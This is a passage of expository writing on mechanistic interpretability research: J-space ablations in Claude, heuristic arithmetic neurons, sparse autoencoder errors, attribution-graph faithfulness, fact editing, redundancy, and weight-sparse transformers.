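The R-lens also suggests that early layers may contain something of this kind. But Claude's activations do seem to change about a third of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a blend of two countries' input vectors and measured, without the lens, how close the activation was to each country. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through, it was usually close to one country or the other. Early layers may therefore contain the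 relevant words before the model has settled on one interpretation.

### One system or many useful directions?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the J-space to the global workspace, their theory of how the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. In the commentaries, they note that the J-space's vectors use the same neurons that carry everything else. Nobody could therefore find or remove the J-space by ablating a particular group of neurons.

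Gurnee and colleagues ran a suggested test of whether the J-space helps a model hold back an obvious response. They gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Ablating the vector for "France" in the J-space's earlier layers had little effect when Claude was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Ablating it in later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. A word's vector can therefore help suppress the word at one depth and produce it at another, so ablating it to stop a model mentioning a subject could have the opposite effect.

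Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing memory across a gap. The test used sequences in which the first word determined the last, such as "violin" at the start and "river" at the end. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space did little harm to the model's prediction of the last word when the two words were adjacent, but impaired it when other words came between them.

Butlin and colleagues accept that some of a model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single system, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and the current contents influence what comes next. The rapid change from animals to colours and the attention heads that copy J-lens vectors are signs of a single system. But the measurements of those heads are averages, so each head might copy only some of the vectors. Nobody has yet explained how a concept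 gets into the J-space.

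## Where is behaviour spread across many parts?

Claude kept writing fluent Spanish when researchers swapped the language in its J-space, so a model can do a lot without relying on the variables there. A few variables elsewhere might still control such behaviours. But researchers have found that some abilities depend on many small contributions, and self-repair suggests that some of these can compensate for the loss of others.

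### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Subtraction has a short algorithm with a few variables, such as the digit to borrow. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four language models use anything like it. The main example, Llama 3 8B, treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer to a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step.

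The researchers first patched attention heads and MLPs between prompts with different answers. They found that a few heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network build up the answer. By a measure based on the right answer's score, this circuit alone did 96% as well as the full model. They then patched single neurons and found that about 200 in each of 16 layers were enough for each operation. That is only 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, but it is still about 3,200 neurons. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for one operation weren't important for the others.

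Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule.

Such rules can add up to an answer. Suppose a model is asked for 226 − 68. One neuron adds 1 to the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to those from 140 to 165, and a third adds 1 to numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three points, so the model answers 158. No single neuron has calculated 226 − 68, and removing any one of the three leaves several numbers tied for the highest score.

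Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other rules evidently compensated for part of the loss. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more, and in Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero. So a fairly small group of neurons can matter on one prompt even though the operation as a whole uses thousands.

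Work from 2025 makes the rules look more related. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represent a number partly as a set of angles, like the hands of several clocks, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The hand with a period of 10 gives the last digit, and the one with a period of 2 separates odd from even. The models seemed to add two numbers by combining their angles, although it wasn't clear exactly how the neurons do this. Anthropic's researchers found one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimated the size of a sum and another that worked out its last digit.

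Many neurons that follow rules about ranges and remainders may therefore be reading and writing a few shared variables. If so, addition involves many neurons but far fewer variables. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for periodic features but considered these features only part of the mechanism, because the rules they found also cover other patterns and operations. They also chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, so different categories might describe the same neurons more simply.

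### What sparse features leave out

Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might describe a computation in fewer pieces than neurons do, but they leave part of it out. With the reconstructions mentioned earlier, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives more recent figures on reconstruction error, from small SAEs trained on ten models.

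The usual measure of reconstruction error can make the loss of information look negligible. In many models, massive activations put most of the variance in one direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction, which was only about 0.11% of the total. Across the models, the SAEs used 64 features at a time and missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

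An SAE can make a few features look pivotal when they aren't. Suppose it has to reconstruct the activation (10, 0) and has features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Using each at a strength of 8.33 gives (5, 6.67) + (5, −6.67) = (10, 0). Ablating one feature leaves (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), whose second coordinate is large when it should be zero. The ablation may do great damage, but only because the two features had large errors in the second coordinate that no longer cancel.

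Delisle and Tan observed this in practice. In five models, roughly 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage had no counterpart when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. Of 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 had no counterpart, depending on the model. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred, but much of the reconstruction error remained.

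An attribution graph uses similar features to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In the version introduced in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, researchers replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLPs' outputs from a limited number of active features. Whatever it fails to predict goes into "error nodes", which have no interpretation. With these included, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so how much the features explain depends on how much the error nodes contribute to that output.

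*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this with two scores, each averaged over 100 prompts. The completeness score, which was about 0.9, is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted toward the nodes that matter most to the answer. The replacement score, which was only 0.58 to 0.62, is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through any error node. The gap makes sense because errors accumulate along a path. If each step avoids error nodes 90% of the time, a path of five steps avoids them all only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

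Smaller models can score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. But these scores don't measure how often a person can understand the graph. In 2025, the method's developers said they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

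A graph can also score well and be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network, with known workings, that reaches its answer in several steps. The transcoder replaced these steps with a sum of shortcuts that gave the same answers. The equivalent in a language model would be a graph in which "Dallas" leads straight to "Austin", omitting "Texas", an intermediate variable that the model used.

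It isn't clear that learned features give shorter explanations than neurons. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 features in Pythia-70M accounted for most of its behaviour when matching verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the smaller circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model. Arora and colleagues concluded that MLP neurons can be as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, with 10 to 100 units active, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another didn't.

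### Where a fact is and where to change it

Early work on how models recall facts seemed to support the view that behaviour is concentrated in a few parts. In 2022, researchers corrupted a model's representation of a subject such as "the Space Needle", then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Restoring the middle MLP layers was especially effective, and changing the weights of one such layer could make the model give a new answer.

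Hase and colleagues tested in 2023 whether tracing results explain why edits succeed, and found almost no relation between the two. If a fact is stored where restoring activations has the largest effect, edits should work best there. But edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

Restoring an activation shows where information about the fact passes on its way to the answer, while an edit only has to add enough support for the new answer. Suppose layer 8 contributes 2 points to "Seattle". Changing layer 5 or layer 12 so that it contributes 5 points to "Paris" can change the answer even if layer 8 still contributes its 2 points.

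*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that after an edit to a model's weights, the replacement score of its attribution graphs had a median drop of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but hardly changed on neighbouring facts. Retraining the transcoder on general text didn't help. The new answer therefore seems to depend partly on something that the original features don't represent, as we would expect if the edit added a new route instead of changing the value of an existing variable.

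### What happens when several features go at once

When many parts contribute to a behaviour, their combined effect may differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied this in Geneformer, a transformer that reads the genes active in a cell instead of words. Across 20 pairs of SAE features from an earlier study, ablating both features together had a median of about 74% of the effect expected from adding up the single ablations. For eight sets of three features, the figure was about 59%. So if ablating each feature alone has an effect of 1, ablating two has an effect of about 1.48 and ablating three about 1.77, which means the third adds only about 0.29.

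Kendiukhov interprets a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects as redundancy. But when two parts back each other up, ablating both does more damage than the single ablations add up to. The joint effect is smaller than the sum when both parts are necessary for the same result, because ablating either one already destroys it.

Effects that point in unrelated directions can also give ratios like these. Two perpendicular effects of size 1 combine to √2, or 71% of their sum, and three combine to √3, or 58%. This may explain part of the result if the ratios ignore the direction of each effect. One set mixed features for DNA damage and cell division, and its ratio was 56%, so the shortfall wasn't limited to features with related functions. The experiment is good evidence that the effect of ablating features together can't be predicted from ablating each one alone, but it doesn't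 show that Geneformer has spare copies.

The same study also tested whether influence is concentrated in a few features, by ablating each of 4,065 features in one layer and recording which later features changed. It found nearly 1.4 million significant effects. Seventy-two features had more than 1,000 each, and the most influential had 2,138, so these 72 account for between 5% and 11% of all the effects. Influence is uneven, but most of it lies outside this group. Eight of the 20 most influential features had no known biological meaning, so a researcher who studied only the features with clear labels would have missed them.

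### When are different circuits one mechanism?

Several complete explanations can fit a network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that were trained on simple true-or-false functions and were small enough that every possible circuit could be checked. One network could have many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

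A single mechanism can have many valid circuits. If ten parts each hold a copy of the answer and any one is enough, then every selection of at least one part is a valid circuit. That gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 valid circuits for the same mechanism.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides a way to tell the difference, using the 75 copying circuits described earlier, some found with rare tokens and others with common ones. The researchers took the connections that appeared only in one token group's circuits and added them to the connections that all groups shared. This raised accuracy on that group by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on the other groups rose 81% to 97% as much, so the connections weren't specialised for the tokens used to find them.

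They also patched activations between prompts from different groups. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched activation at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same group. Later layers could use the activation equally well whichever group it came from.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one opening token, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads in the later layers and that recalling the table relied on MLPs. This time, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their combined connections, compared with 79% for circuits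 found by repeated searches on the same rule.

Two circuits can therefore count as one mechanism if each works on the other's inputs and the model accepts activations swapped between them.

The copying circuits are still spread across many connections. Removing any one circuit brought accuracy to zero or nearly zero, so the models had no complete backup. But in the largest model, the connections common to all the circuits recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. The model apparently depends on a few fixed connections plus enough others from a larger pool, and it matters little which others. An explanation that lists only one set of connections will therefore make some of them look more necessary than they are.

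Much of the accuracy of a short list of components may come from connections that the search did not select. Many studies keep every output of a component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of its connections. Doing this raised the accuracy of the common connections by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Can training prevent the spread?

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights had to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily read from or write to many places, so it is harder for the model to spread a concept out.

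The researchers tested these models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, searching for the smallest circuit that still performed each task well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary, and found that ablating one while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

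One circuit determines whether a model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In an early MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates its type, with positive values for double and negative for single. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections in the entire model, so a person could inspect everything they do.

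Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, which concentrate behaviour in this way, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models. A post about this work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the need to train a new model as a downside that its author accepts because the circuits are so clean.

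The circuits may be less faithful than they look. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a replication with small models trained on children's stories, in which sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task in which the model had to say "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

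In another test, the prompts had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by using the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The full model was usually right even when both names had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. Many of the circuits used the second name instead. The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may have given more faithful circuits. Still, a small circuit that does the task isn't necessarily the one the model uses, even in a model trained to have small circuits.

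In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without first choosing a task. They ablated one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance on new text, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models passed reliably, as did 10% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training made single weights much easier to understand, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that reliably passed.

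Removing weights after training doesn't have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of an image classifier's weights and retrained the rest. The circuits for recognising single classes then had about a third or a ninth as many weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. They had slightly more nodes than in the original model, where the average circuit used about 11,000 of 74,160 nodes (15%). The language models were far sparser and lost their connections gradually during training, which may be why they ended up with more compact solutions.

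### Choosing where a concept goes

Sparse training encourages a model to use few parts, but researchers still have to find them. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead chose a direction for a concept before training. They used small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. For examples labelled "red", training added a penalty of

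1 − z·v

where z is the compressed colour, scaled to length 1, and v is the chosen direction. The penalty is zero when z points along v and grows as it turns away. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough, and all 60 training runs produced the intended arrangement.

In the network the researchers examined most closely, projecting out the chosen direction raised the error on red from 0 to 0.28 and left lime, purple and grey intact. Replacing red with a medium grey would give an error of 0.25, so the network had lost nearly everything specific to red. Permanently deleting the weights for that dimension also destroyed cyan, because the network had used the same dimension to represent it. The researchers solved this in a second design by adding penalties that pushed other colours away from that dimension.

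This is a clear case of training a network to have a variable that people can find and remove. But a network with only four or five dimensions has little room for a second copy of "red". A language model could put a concept along the chosen direction and still keep enough information elsewhere to work without that direction. Testing this would require ablating the direction in a large model, and "deception" may not be as easy to label as a colour.

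### What a concentrated network shows about ordinary ones

The sparse models show that closing a string or counting brackets doesn't inherently require hundreds of parts. Any further spread in an ordinary model must come from how it learned the task or how it packs many tasks together. This spread may be useful, since overlapping features may let an ordinary model do more with the same number of neurons. That could partly explain why sparse models need more compute, although hardware and training methods designed for dense models also contribute. Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread across several nodes in their own sparse models, especially on harder tasks, and they acknowledge that some complex abilities may have no simple description.

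The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Doing the same with the variable for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Like other steering results, these don't show that the ordinary model normally relies on the translated direction.

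Better evidence comes from a mistake that the researchers predicted. One sparse model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The model should therefore start using too few closing brackets as nested lists get longer, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, although nobody had trained them to be sparse or found the circuit in them.
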